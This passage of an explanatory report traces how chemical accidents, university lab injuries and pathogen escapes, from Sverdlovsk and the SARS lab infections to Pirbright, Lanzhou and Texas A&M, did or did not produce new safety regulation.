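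The proposal drew about 31,000 comments. Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) said in August that a final rule was expected late in the year and that the existing requirements still applied. Earthjustice still described the rollback as a proposal in late September. The 2024 rule therefore remained law that autumn, but companies had good reason to delay spending money to comply with it.

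The right-to-know law has lasted better than the accident-prevention rule, mostly because Congress wrote the main reporting duties into the Act. In 2006 EPA let more companies file a shorter form for the Toxics Release Inventory, and Congress reversed the change in 2009. For accident prevention, Congress asked EPA for "reasonable regulations" and left most of the content to the agency, so a later administration can rewrite the rule without a vote in Congress.

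### The fight over the Board

The Board depends on Congress for its annual funding. The Trump White House tried to abolish the Board in all five budget requests it made between 2017 and January 2026, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* (2026). The Spokesman-Review reported that the plan for 2026 was to end the Board's funding permanently by 30 September. Congress instead approved $14 million for the Board in January 2026, with large majorities in both houses.

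On 26 May 2026, a tank collapsed at a paper mill in Longview, Washington. The collapse released about 900,000 gallons of white liquor, a hot, highly caustic fluid that mills use to turn wood into pulp, and killed 11 workers. ABC7's *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (2026) called it one of the deadliest American workplace disasters in recent decades.

The Board's investigators soon found clear warnings from before the accident. PaperAge's *CSB Says White Liquor Tank at Nippon Dynawave Mill Needed Repair* (2026) reports that a contractor inspected the tank in July 2025 and judged it "not fit for continued service" unless the company repaired it. Two later inspections also found that much of the steel was too thin. The company neither repaired the tank nor took it out of use. Stricter risk management rules might not have helped, because white liquor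 is not on EPA's list. But without the Board, the public might have waited years for a lawsuit to disclose those inspection reports.

The Board still faced cuts after the disaster. Eight days later, the House Appropriations Committee approved a 2027 spending bill by 35 votes to 27 (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Interior and Environment Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill would give the Board $8 million, $6 million less than in 2026 (House Appropriations Committee Democrats, *FY27 Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies Summary*). The President again requested no money for the Board (CSB, *Budget Request FY 2027*).

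By August, the House and Senate had each passed a stopgap bill in case they could not agree on a full budget. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2026), the House version would last until 4 December and the Senate version until 11 December. The Board had therefore survived into the autumn of 2026, but neither bill secured its funding beyond those dates.

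### Four accidents in university laboratories

In August 1996, Karen Wetterhahn, a Dartmouth College chemistry professor who studied how toxic metals damage cells, spilled a few drops of dimethylmercury on her gloved hand while preparing a sample. She was working in a ventilated cabinet and wearing disposable latex gloves, which most chemists would then have thought adequate. Symptoms appeared months later, and she died of mercury poisoning on 8 June 1997.

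After dimethylmercury poisoned Karen Wetterhahn, a chemist at Dartmouth, her colleagues had latex gloves like hers tested and learned that the compound passes through them in seconds. They published a warning to other chemists before she died. OSHA fined Dartmouth $13,500 for not adequately training staff in the limits of disposable gloves, and in 1998 the agency advised laboratories to avoid the compound or wear much more resistant gloves. Most chemists who had used dimethylmercury to calibrate their instruments switched to something else. Publishing the facts achieved much of what a rule could have, because the problem was a lack of knowledge.

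Sheri Sangji's death was different because the danger was well known. On 29 December 2008, Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), was using a syringe to transfer tert-butyllithium, a liquid that ignites on contact with air. The plunger came out, and her clothes caught fire. She was not wearing a protective coat. She died on 16 January 2009.

Two months earlier, university inspectors had found that people in her laboratory were not wearing protective coats, but nobody had fixed the problem. California's workplace safety agency fined UCLA $31,875, mainly for lack of training and protective clothing. The fine was small for a large university, but a later report by one of the agency's investigators recommended a charge of manslaughter.

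In December 2011, Los Angeles prosecutors charged the university's governing body and Patrick Harran, the professor who ran the laboratory, with felonies under state labour law, but not with manslaughter. The case was apparently the first American criminal prosecution over a death in a university laboratory. The university settled in 2012 by accepting responsibility for conditions in the laboratory, agreeing to stricter safety measures on all its campuses and funding a $500,000 scholarship in Sangji's name. Under a 2014 agreement, Harran did community service and paid $10,000 to a burns centre, and he was never convicted.

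The Texas Tech accident was not fatal, but it led to the fullest investigation. In January 2010 Preston Brown, a graduate student, was working on a federally funded project to detect explosives. His supervisors had set a limit of 100 milligrams for the material he was making. He and a colleague made about 10 grams, a hundred times as much, to have enough for all their tests. It exploded while Brown was breaking up lumps in a mortar. He lost three fingers and injured an eye.

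The Chemical Safety Board's investigation at Texas Tech, reported in 2011, was its first full inquiry into a university laboratory. It found that nobody had written the limit into a formal procedure or made sure everyone knew about it. Two earlier near misses in the department had not led to better supervision. The Board also criticised OSHA's 1990 laboratory standard for concentrating on poisonous chemicals and giving little attention to explosions and fires. OSHA could not fine Texas Tech because federal workplace law does not cover state employers, and Texas has no state programme that covers them. The university tightened its oversight, and the American Chemical Society wrote guidance on assessing hazards in research, as the Board had recommended.

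In March 2016, Thea Ekins-Coward, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Hawaii, was preparing a pressurised mixture of hydrogen, oxygen and carbon dioxide to feed bacteria when the tank exploded and she lost an arm. The day before, a smaller tank had made a cracking sound and flashed inside. She had also noticed static shocks, but the work continued. Hawaii's workplace safety agency, which covers state employers, proposed fines of $115,500 for 15 violations.

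Hawaii requested an investigation from the University of California's Center for Laboratory Safety, which was created because of Sangji's death. The investigators concluded that a static spark had probably ignited the gas, and that nobody had properly assessed the danger of storing hydrogen and oxygen together under pressure. They recommended formal reviews of hazardous experiments and better reporting of near misses, much as the Chemical Safety Board had done after the Texas Tech accident.

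### Why universities changed practice more than law

None of these accidents led to a federal law on university laboratories, and OSHA did not rewrite its laboratory standard. One reason is that American law already covered most of the failures. An employer must train its workers and give them suitable protection, whether it runs a factory or a chemistry department. After Sangji's death, prosecutors were willing to apply existing law to a professor. The Texas Tech case exposed a gap in the law, but closing it would have meant extending federal workplace rules to all state employers, and one student's injury could not generate enough political support for such a large change.

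Another reason is that each accident hurt one laboratory worker. People living nearby had no reason to fear for their own safety, and there was no local campaign like those at Institute or Cambridge. Universities could also treat each accident as a technical lesson about gloves or syringes.

Liability probably changed behaviour at the University of California more than the fine did. The fine was against the university, but a felony charge threatened a professor with prison. The university had good reason to record who was responsible for what, and professors elsewhere had reason to check whether their students wore protective coats. The effect on other universities is harder to measure because nobody keeps a complete national count of their accidents.

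The limited evidence suggests that the change was partial. In 2013, Richard Van Noorden reported in *Nature* on a survey of about 2,400 scientists, which the University of California's centre had helped to run. About 86% believed their laboratories were safe places to work, yet nearly half had been injured in a laboratory.

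## Why did some pathogen escapes bring rules quickly and others not?

An escaped pathogen is harder to trace than an explosion in a university laboratory, because people fall ill days or weeks later, often somewhere else, and may have caught the disease naturally. After SARS infected laboratory workers in Asia in 2003 and 2004, and after foot-and-mouth virus escaped in England in 2007, investigators found the probable source within months and governments tightened their rules. After anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, the government lied about the cause for 13 years, and no binding rule followed. Openness partly explains the difference, but how fast a government could act also depended on the laws and agencies it already had.

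### Singapore and Taipei, 2003

SARS, or severe acute respiratory syndrome, is a viral pneumonia that killed nearly 800 people before the epidemic ended in July 2003. It reappeared four times over the next year or so, three of those times from a laboratory.

On 23 August 2003, a 27-year-old doctoral student visited the Environmental Health Institute in Singapore to prepare a stock of West Nile virus. The institute was also working with SARS virus. Demaneuf's *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, the fullest comparison of the three SARS incidents, reports that the student received 20 minutes of training in biosafety level 3 procedures and then worked alone for another 20. The paper was written for DRASTIC, a group that investigates the unresolved origin of COVID-19. The student fell ill three days after the visit. Doctors at Singapore General Hospital were still watching for SARS, and tests confirmed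 on 8 September that he had it.

The health ministry appointed 11 local and foreign experts to investigate. WHO's *SARS case in Singapore linked to accidental laboratory contamination* (2003) reported that they found SARS virus in the student's West Nile samples, and that its genome closely matched that of the virus taken from him. They found no sign that he had caught it from another person. The ministry published their conclusions 15 days after the diagnosis. The student had exposed 84 people, none of whom fell ill. AFP's *Environment chief apologises for latest Singapore SARS case* (2003) reported that the environment minister, whose ministry was responsible for the laboratory, apologised and took responsibility.

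The experts never established how SARS virus had got into the samples, but they found that the laboratory kept poor records and had no inventory of its viruses. Singapore Ministry of Health's *The Review Panel On New SARS Case And Biosafety* (2003) says the panel also inspected the country's other level 3 laboratories and found that their standards varied widely. The panel recommended a national law, with certification and regular audits.

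Singapore's Biological Agents and Toxins Act came into force on 3 January 2006, according to the Ministry of Health's *About BATA*. Anyone working with the more dangerous agents needs official approval, and outside certifiers must check the facility every year. The operator must train staff, keep an inventory and appoint a biosafety committee. The director of medical services can close a laboratory at once. These duties correspond closely to the faults the panel had found.

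The SARS infection was only one of the reasons for the Act. Sadasivan (2005), in *The Biological Agents And Toxins Act Second Reading Speech*, began with the American anthrax letters of 2001 and also cited Singapore's ambition to be a centre of biomedical research. Satku (2005), the country's chief medical official, said in *Redi Regional Meeting On International Laboratory Biosafety & Biosecurity* that a national committee had been appointed to study gaps in biosafety, and that after the infection "no efforts were spared to hasten" a law based on its advice. Singapore would probably have regulated its growing number of laboratories anyway, but later.

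The Taipei case took longer to become known because the infected man, a lieutenant-colonel named Chan, hid it. He studied SARS at a military institute with Taiwan's only level 4 laboratory. In early December 2003 he found that a waste bag had leaked inside a sealed cabinet. Disinfecting the cabinet properly with hydrogen peroxide vapour would have taken hours, and he was about to fly to a conference in Singapore. He could not reach the spill from outside, so he put his head inside the cabinet to spray the spill with alcohol, waited ten minutes and wiped it up. Taipei Times (2003) reported that the health department thought he had most likely caught the virus while working without protective gear.

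Chan developed a fever on 10 December, after returning to Taiwan, but stayed at home for six days. His father told a television interviewer that Chan feared bringing shame on his laboratory and country, and that he went to hospital only after his father threatened to kill himself. This is an extreme example of a common fear. Manheim and Lewis point out that workers may expect blame for an accident even if they took every precaution, and Chan knew he had not taken them all.

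Once doctors had diagnosed Chan, the authorities quickly closed the laboratory, traced his contacts and invited WHO to investigate. Between 74 and 95 people were quarantined, depending on the report, and none caught the disease. The WHO team found that researchers worked shifts of 12 to 14 hours and had no procedure for reporting incidents. Chan had lost his access card and borrowed another, so the records did not show that he had been in the laboratory.

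Taiwan had no biosafety regulations at the time. It later introduced rules on infectious materials and revised them in March 2014, according to Wu, Tsai and Tseng's *Changes and Prospects of Infectious Biological Materials Management in Taiwan*. It is unclear how much Chan's case influenced these rules, because the 2003 epidemic had already given Taiwan reason to tighten its control of infectious disease.

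### Beijing, 2004

Tighter controls after the Taipei case did not prevent SARS infections at a Beijing laboratory. On 18 December 2003, WHO published stricter guidelines for handling the virus, and China's health ministry ordered laboratories to tighten their controls. Officials inspected the country's 15 to 20 biosafety level 3 laboratories at the end of the month. A press report that month described strict procedures at the best known of them, the National Institute of Virology in Beijing, but two of its students had caught SARS by February 2004.

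Both students recovered, and the public did not hear about their cases. Two more researchers at the institute fell ill in late March and mid-April. One, a graduate student, travelled home by train while ill. Her mother nursed her, caught the disease and died. A hospital nurse also caught it from the student and passed it to five other people.

The government reported the outbreak on 22 April and closed the institute the next day. Officials quarantined at least 747 people, and the spread stopped. They initially counted nine cases, but antibody tests in May uncovered the two from February, bringing the total to 11. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, suspect that the institute had known about those two cases earlier, since both students had been in hospital. Demaneuf also suspects a cover-up, but neither account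 proves one.

Finding the source took longer in China than in Singapore. In May, WHO had still not identified a single cause, and neither of the researchers who fell ill that spring was known to have worked directly with live SARS virus. USINFO's *China's Latest SARS Outbreak Has Ended, U.N. Health Agency Says* (2004) reprints the statement in which WHO warned that the exact cause might never be known. By July, WHO had identified a likely cause, according to Infection Control Today. Staff in an ordinary laboratory had been using SARS virus that colleagues in the level 3 laboratory had supposedly killed, and the dates of this work matched those of the infections. Chinese officials were more definite, concluding that researchers had used an untested method to kill the virus and had not checked that it worked.

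The director and deputy director of the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention, which ran the institute, resigned. On 12 November 2004 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued national regulations on laboratories that handle pathogens. China Daily's *Regulations passed to prevent virus spread* (2004) says the State Council acted in response to the Beijing infections. Laboratories at the two lower biosafety levels may not experiment on highly dangerous microbes. Those at the two higher levels need a certificate and official approval for such work, and must report accidents. If a similar accident happens, the heads of the laboratory and of the institution that owns it face dismissal.

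China Daily (2004) reported in May that the three SARS incidents had led officials to release new technical requirements for laboratories early, which implies that they were already working on them. Ministries also had their own separate rules. Zhang (2026), in *China's regulatory regime for medical biotechnology*, attributes the stricter system to the SARS epidemic and the laboratory infections together. The infections probably explain why the rules came quickly and included penalties for individuals.

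The regulations did not fully address the failure in Beijing, because a ban on studying dangerous microbes in ordinary laboratories does not stop researchers who believe theirs are dead. Preventing that mistake requires testing each batch before it leaves the level 3 laboratory.

### Pirbright, 2007

Foot-and-mouth disease rarely infects people, but it spreads so easily among cattle, sheep and pigs that one infected farm can stop a country's meat exports. An epidemic in 2001 had cost Britain billions of pounds. When vets confirmed the disease on a farm in Surrey on 3 August 2007, the government immediately banned the movement of livestock.

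Officials had a likely source by the next day. The virus matched a strain isolated in 1967 that no longer circulated anywhere. The Institute for Animal Health, a publicly funded research centre, and Merial, a vaccine company, were both using it at Pirbright, a few kilometres from the farm. The main evidence against the site came from the reference laboratory at the institute, which identified the strain.

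Investigators concluded that the virus had most likely leaked from a damaged drain. Merial treated its waste with chemicals that killed only some of the virus, then piped it to the institute's plant for final treatment. The pipe leaked into the ground during a wet July, and lorries from a building project probably carried contaminated mud past nearby farms. Merial handled the virus in volumes of up to 10,000 litres and the institute in tiny amounts, which suggests that the virus came from Merial's waste. But each organisation blamed the other, and the investigators could not determine which was the source.

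According to Dhawan and colleagues, the outbreak infected 278 animals on eight premises, and officials had 1,578 animals slaughtered. The estimated losses were £200 million. The government lifted its restrictions too early, in September, because its surveillance had missed an infected farm that linked the first group of cases to a second.

The government commissioned three reviews. Brian Spratt, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, examined safety at Pirbright and reported within about a month. He criticised the state of the drains. The organisations on the site had known about the drains for years but disagreed over who should pay for repairs. Sir Iain Anderson, who had led an inquiry into the 2001 epidemic, reviewed the government's response. He found it much better than in 2001 but strongly criticised how the site had been run and regulated.

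Sir Bill Callaghan, a former chairman of the Health and Safety Commission, reviewed the rules. Pirbright already needed a licence to hold the virus. The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs issued the licence, inspected the site and paid for much of the institute's research, so an inspector who demanded expensive repairs might have been asking his own department to pay for them. Callaghan recommended that the Health and Safety Executive, which already regulated work with human pathogens, should take over animal pathogens too.

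The government accepted this in December 2007, and the Executive took over inspection and enforcement in 2008. A new order on animal pathogens replaced the 1998 order. Britain never fully merged its rules on human and animal pathogens, but it corrected the conflict of interest less than a year after the escape. As in the Birmingham smallpox case, the evidence justified a better rule even though it was too weak to assign blame.

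### Sverdlovsk, 1979

In April 1979, people in the south of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, began dying of anthrax. The city contained Compound 19, a military site where the Soviet Union produced anthrax for weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union had joined, banned such production, so admitting an accident would have meant admitting a much more serious offence.

Officials claimed that the victims had caught intestinal anthrax by eating contaminated meat from illegal traders, and they had stray dogs killed. The KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. A Russian-language émigré magazine published reports of an accident at a military site that November, and in 1980 the United States formally raised its suspicions. The Soviet government denied the allegations and refused to let independent scientists investigate.

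Some Western scientists found the meat story credible, including Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who had supported recombinant DNA research during the Cambridge debate. Anthrax was common in livestock in the region, and people kept falling ill for about six weeks. That seemed too long for a single cloud of spores, but bad meat could have stayed on sale that long.

In May 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, who had led the Communist Party in Sverdlovsk in 1979, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. He gave no details that anyone could check. Two pathologists in the city, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, provided better evidence. They had kept tissue samples and autopsy notes despite the KGB, and in 1993 they and American colleagues published findings from 42 victims. The damage was concentrated in the lymph nodes of the chest, which showed that the victims had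 inhaled the spores.

Meselson took a team to the city in 1992 and 1993. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist, interviewed survivors and the families of the dead to find out where each victim had lived and worked. The team then mapped where the patients had been during the day in early April. Of the 66 they could place, 57 had been in a narrow strip running from the military site to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cows had died in six villages further along the same line, the most distant about 50 kilometres away.

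Weather records from the city's airport dated the release to Monday 2 April, just before the first people fell ill. The wind blew along that line that day, and seldom did at other times around then. Several victims were reservists who had started a training course inside the strip that same day. Contaminated meat would have made people ill wherever it was sold, rather than along the path of the wind. Meselson and his colleagues published this analysis in *Science* in 1994, and it settled where the anthrax had come from.

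It is still unclear what went wrong inside the compound. Former Soviet officials have said that workers removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and that the next shift ran the machinery for hours without one, but no official inquiry has confirmed this. The death toll is also uncertain. Meselson's team documented 66 deaths, but some witnesses put the number above 100.

No binding rule followed the Sverdlovsk outbreak. In 1986 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange information every year about high-containment laboratories and unusual outbreaks, partly because of suspicions about Sverdlovsk. But many governments sent no information, and the treaty still has no inspectors. In September 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to visit one another's sites, but the arrangement collapsed within a few years.

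### The influenza strain of 1977

The influenza strain that reappeared in 1977 spread much further than anthrax, and its source is still unknown. It surfaced in north-eastern China in May 1977, reached the Soviet Union and then spread around the world. Most people who fell ill were under 21, because older people had been exposed to similar viruses before 1957. Its descendants caused seasonal influenza until 2009.

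The main evidence that people reintroduced the virus is that it had barely changed. Influenza viruses mutate constantly, but this one closely resembled strains from 1949 and 1950, as a virus stored in a freezer would. Some scientists proposed that it had survived in an animal instead. In 2006 researchers reported finding similar viruses in Siberian lake ice, but a later analysis traced the supposed lake virus to a laboratory strain.

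There are three main explanations of how people released it:

- **A laboratory accident.** Many laboratories kept old strains. In 1976 an outbreak of swine influenza at Fort Dix, an American army base, renewed interest in related viruses, so researchers may have thawed one to study it.
- **A vaccine trial.** Many samples of the virus grew poorly at higher temperatures, a trait that researchers select for when they weaken a virus to make a live vaccine. Peter Palese, an American virologist, wrote in 2004 that a Chinese colleague, Chi-Ming Chu, had told him of trials on several thousand military recruits. The virus also appeared in several parts of China at about the same time, which fits a trial better than one infected worker.
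- **A weapon.** There is no direct evidence for this, and a mild disease that mostly affects the young would have made a poor weapon.

A vaccine trial seems to fit the evidence best, but Chu's account is second-hand and not every sample had the temperature trait.

Dhawan and colleagues favour an accidental escape, possibly while researchers were selecting a weakened strain for a vaccine.

A South American outbreak gives some reason for caution about the freezer argument. In 1995 Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a mosquito-borne disease of horses and people, infected at least 100,000 people in Venezuela and Colombia and killed about 300. The virus was identical to one that a local laboratory used for diagnostic tests, and many investigators suspected an escape. But between 2000 and 2003 nearly the same virus turned up in places with no such laboratory nearby. It had apparently circulated in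 nature for years with very little change, and the scientists who had suggested a laboratory origin reconsidered. Nobody has found anything comparable for human influenza, so the argument about the 1977 strain remains strong.

Chinese and Soviet virologists denied that a laboratory was responsible. Western scientists avoided the subject because they wanted to keep working with these colleagues, which was reasonable, since tracking influenza depends on countries sharing samples. But no government held an inquiry, and no rule on old influenza strains or vaccine trials followed.

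### Lanzhou, 2019

After the brucellosis release at Lanzhou, officials explained the cause fairly quickly but were slow to count the victims. In July and August 2019, a state-owned animal vaccine factory used expired disinfectant to treat waste gas from its fermentation tanks. Live bacteria escaped, and the wind carried them to a veterinary research institute and nearby neighbourhoods. The first cases came to light at the institute in November, and 181 people there had tested positive by December. Officials publicly blamed the factory that month and soon revoked its licence to make the vaccine.

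The full scale emerged much later. In September 2020 the city's health commission announced 3,245 cases, and by the end of November it had counted 10,528 among 68,571 people tested. These figures count positive tests, including some from people without symptoms. No deaths were reported. Dhawan and colleagues criticise the lack of published clinical data, without which outsiders cannot tell how many people became seriously ill.

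China adopted its Biosecurity Law on 17 October 2020, between those two announcements, but the release did not prompt it. The bill had reached the national legislature a year earlier, before the first Lanzhou cases came to light. Zhang attributes its quick passage to COVID-19 and does not credit Lanzhou. *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily, 2020) calls for uniform national standards for pathogen laboratories. One article also applies laboratory rules to factory workshops that handle pathogens, such as the one at Lanzhou. That article may reflect the release, but a law meant to cover every biological risk might have included it anyway.

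China already had detailed rules when the Lanzhou factory failed. Shi (2014), in *Chinese Biosafety Laws and Regulations*, had described the country as close to "an almost ideal system" of technical standards. Yet in 2017, 51 animal health workers in the same province had tested positive after an outbreak linked to another brucellosis vaccine. In December 2020, after the Lanzhou failure, 61 workers at a company in Chongqing tested positive. Investigators found poor technique and ineffective protective equipment in both cases. These were failures to follow rules, and another law would not necessarily have prevented them.

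### What delay cost

Delay destroyed irreplaceable evidence. In Singapore, investigators could still test the student's samples. At Sverdlovsk, Meselson's team had to rely on memories, gravestones and whatever the pathologists had hidden. They could locate the source, but they could not inspect the filter or question the workers who had run the shift without it.

The Soviet cover-up also delayed useful medical knowledge. The Sverdlovsk cases showed that people can fall ill more than a month after inhaling anthrax spores. This helped persuade American doctors in 2001 to give 60 days of antibiotics to people exposed to the anthrax letters. If the Soviet government had told the truth in 1979, doctors elsewhere could have learned about these late illnesses more than a decade earlier.

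It is harder to judge what rules the concealment prevented, because nobody knows what an honest Soviet inquiry would have led to. The 1977 flu outbreak shows this difficulty most clearly. If a laboratory worker caught the virus, old strains need better containment. If a vaccine trial spread it, regulators need to control what researchers may give to volunteers. Governments could have tightened both without knowing which happened, but they had no obvious reason to prioritize either.

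### Why the speed varied

The times below run from the escape, or from the first known infection.

| Escape | Time to disclosure | Time to attribution | Time to a new binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, 2003 | 16 days | 1 month | 28 months |
| Taipei, 2003 | 12 days | Less than a month | Unclear |
| Beijing, 2004 | About 2 months | About 5 months | About 9 months |
| Pirbright, 2007 | 1 to 3 weeks | Less than a month, to the site | About 9 months |
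| Lanzhou, 2019 | About 4 months | About 5 months | None clearly linked to it |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | About 7 months, unofficially | 13 to 15 years | None |
| Influenza, 1977 | Never officially | Never | None |

Disclosing an incident quickly does not guarantee that new rules will follow quickly. Singapore was the most open about its failure but took about three times as long as China or Britain to change the law. It had no general biosafety statute to amend, so officials had to draft one, consult laboratories and take it through parliament. China's cabinet could issue regulations without a legislative vote. Britain already had a licensing system for animal pathogens and experienced inspectors, so ministers mainly had to transfer a responsibility from one agency to another.

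Political systems explain less of the difference than one might expect. China kept quiet about the 1977 influenza strain but reported the 2004 Beijing outbreak and punished senior officials. By then, its concealment of the original SARS epidemic had embarrassed it abroad and led to the health minister's dismissal. Democracies do not always investigate either, and Britain did not after the 1966 smallpox outbreak. But authoritarian governments can keep secrets for longer. The evidence from Sverdlovsk became available only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

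Disclosure came fastest where people outside the laboratory were likely to notice the disease and had reason to report it. Hospitals in Singapore and Taipei were looking for SARS. Farmers and vets in Surrey could recognize foot-and-mouth disease, and international rules require governments to report it within 24 hours of confirmation. Dhawan and colleagues think that the threat of trade bans makes countries report animal diseases more reliably than human ones. Governments often have an incentive not to report human diseases. Ross and Harper note that no government wants its country on a list of places where laboratory breaches have started outbreaks.

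These comparisons rest on a few well-documented cases, and the ones that brought rules quickly were also the easiest to trace to a laboratory. SARS had stopped circulating in people, and the Pirbright strain existed only in laboratories, so a single case was enough to raise suspicion of an escape. An escape of seasonal influenza might go unnoticed even in a country with honest officials and good inspectors.

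## How did accidents change American pathogen rules?

The United States first regulated dangerous pathogens to prevent deliberate misuse rather than accidental escape. Congress passed its two main laws on the subject, in 1996 and 2002, after deliberate acts. Accidents later led agencies to amend the regulations under those laws and to attach new conditions to research grants. The suspicion that COVID-19 came from a Chinese laboratory, which nobody has proved or ruled out, strongly influenced the newest funding rules.

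### From mail-order plague to the anthrax letters

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio microbiologist with links to white supremacist groups, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by post, and a supplier in Maryland sent them. Owning the bacteria was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud for making false statements in his order. That spring a cult had released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, and a bomb had killed 168 people in Oklahoma City.

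In 1996, Congress passed the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act, which required the health department to regulate the transfer of certain pathogens and toxins between laboratories. The department's list of these pathogens and toxins became the select agent list. Keith Rhodes of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's investigative agency, described the law's effects in testimony (Rhodes (2007), in *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories*).

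The 1996 rules covered orders like Harris's, but they applied only to laboratories that sent or received a listed agent. A laboratory that already had anthrax could keep it without telling anyone. So when somebody mailed anthrax to journalists and senators in 2001, the government had no complete list of the places it might have come from.

The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 made registration mandatory for everyone who possessed a select agent and required the government to keep a national database of the people and places that held these agents. It also barred people whom law enforcement considered a risk from access to them.

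In 2002, investigators did not know who had sent the anthrax letters. The researcher they later blamed worked at an army laboratory that was authorized to hold anthrax, and a criminal records check would probably have cleared him. The rules addressed this insider risk in 2012, four years after the FBI identified him. They required laboratories holding the most dangerous agents to assess whether staff were suitable before giving them access, and to keep monitoring them afterwards.

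Besides a law meant to prevent another attack, the letters led to many more laboratories. Officials decided that the country had too few high-containment laboratories to develop treatments and vaccines against such attacks, and Congress paid for more. Rhodes counted five biosafety level 4 laboratories before the 2001 attacks and 15 in 2007, including at least one still being planned. None of the 12 federal agencies that GAO surveyed knew how many level 3 and level 4 laboratories the country had. Experts told GAO that human error made some accidents inevitable in any such laboratory and that new ones with inexperienced staff would be riskier, so the expansion made accidents more likely.

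### What a registered laboratory must do

To register to hold a select agent, a laboratory must explain what it will do with the agent and supply a floor plan showing where staff will use and store it. It must also show that it follows the relevant advice in the standard federal biosafety handbook. For most laboratories that handbook is only guidance, but registration makes it enforceable.

The laboratory names a "responsible official", who answers for its compliance. Registration lasts three years. The laboratory must get approval before it transfers an agent or runs "restricted" experiments, such as making an agent resistant to a drug that doctors use against it. It must also train its staff and keep records of its stocks and of everyone who enters the rooms where it keeps them.

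If an agent goes missing or escapes its primary barrier, the laboratory must tell the government immediately and follow up with a written report. The maximum fine for an organisation is $500,000 per violation, according to Rhodes. Anyone who lies on a registration form can go to prison for up to five years.

### Texas A&M

In February 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis after cleaning a chamber used to expose animals to airborne bacteria. Two months later, blood tests showed that three other workers had been exposed to the bacterium that causes Q fever, a flu-like disease that is rarely fatal. The university said that none of the three became ill, and it reported neither event.

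Inspectors from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) visited that year while the researcher with brucellosis was at home sick, but nobody at the university told them about the infection, according to Fierce Biotech's *CDC lab inspection process under scrutiny*.

The Sunshine Project, a small campaign group in Austin, had more success when it used state freedom of information law to ask Texas A&M for its records. The group was examining universities that hoped to host a planned national biodefence laboratory. In a press release reproduced in Fierce Biotech's *Bioweapons Infections Hit Texas A&M University Again*, it said its requests began in October 2006 and accused officials of a cover-up.

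In April 2007 the university finally told CDC about the brucellosis case, and the Sunshine Project made it public. The group revealed the Q fever exposures in late June, and on 30 June CDC ordered the university to stop all work with select agents. According to CIDRAP's *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007), a CDC spokesman said the agency had never issued such a broad suspension.

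The university said it had thought it had to report only confirmed illnesses, not exposures. This might explain why it didn't report the Q fever exposures, but the researcher with brucellosis had a confirmed illness. The university took about a year to file a report. Campus Safety's *Texas A&M under Investigation for Missing Disease Reports* noted that the rules allowed at most seven days.

CDC sent 18 investigators in July, and CIDRAP's *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007) lists their findings. Three vials of a select agent were missing. People without approval had gained access to select agents at least seven times, and staff had worn protective clothing outside the laboratory. The university had not obtained approval for some of its *Brucella* experiments, and the researcher who caught brucellosis was not authorised to work with the bacterium.

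In February 2008 Texas A&M agreed to pay $1 million, the largest penalty yet under the select agent rules. It had offered $10,000 the previous September (Katsnelson, *$1 million fine for biosafety snafus*). By then it had hired more safety staff, tightened access and introduced unannounced inspections (Occupational Health & Safety, *A&M to Pay $1 Million for Safety Failures at Biodefense Labs*, 2008).

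### What the concealment added to the penalty

The settlement did not set a separate amount for each violation. *Select Agents and Toxins*, from the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), summarizes the case and lists 13 allegations. Two of them are failing to report exposures and failing to investigate whether three workers' raised antibody levels came from their work. The rest concern matters such as training, access, records and unapproved experiments.

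Other settlements give some idea of what the silence cost:

| Settlement | What the inspector general alleged | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina university, 2006 | Six failures involving registration, safety plans and records | $50,000 |
| California laboratory, 2007 | Badly packed shipments that leaked a select agent, and unauthorised access | $450,000 |
| Texas A&M, 2008 | Thirteen failures, including unreported exposures | $1 million |
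| Wisconsin university, 2009 | Restricted experiments without approval, which the university reported itself | $40,000 |

The South Carolina case, from HHS OIG's *Select Agents and Toxins Archive*, shares about half of the items on the Texas A&M list but cost a twentieth as much. The Wisconsin case was also serious. dvm360's *UW professor banned from laboratory for unauthorized brucellosis research* (2010) appears to describe the same case, in which a laboratory at the University of Wisconsin–Madison worked without permission on antibiotic-resistant *Brucella*. The university came forward and co-operated, and paid a twenty-fifth of what Texas A&M did.

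These comparisons suggest that concealment was expensive, but they can't isolate its effect. The Texas case also involved an infection and many more violations than the Wisconsin one. Texas A&M proposed the $1 million itself because its new president, Elsa Murano, wanted the suspended research to restart. The university may have paid more than the inspector general could easily have won, although fines of up to $500,000 each for more than a dozen violations could in theory have exceeded $6 million.

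The suspension, which had lasted more than seven months when the university settled, probably hurt it more than the fine. If the university had reported the brucellosis case on time, CDC might have treated it as an ordinary accident, though the agency might also have found the unauthorised work. CIDRAP's *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* (2008) reported that Edward Hammond, who ran the Sunshine Project, thought publicity deterred other universities more than the fine did.

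The case changed the rules only modestly. Congress held a hearing in October 2007, and the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* set out options including certifying laboratories and extending the Select Agent Program, but no new law followed. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) recommended a clearer definition of exposure. The programme issued one in 2010, which addressed the university's excuse, and set up an anonymous hotline so that staff who knew about an accident could report it safely. GAO also wanted one body to assess the country's high-containment laboratories as a whole, but White House staff did not reply until 2012, when they disagreed.

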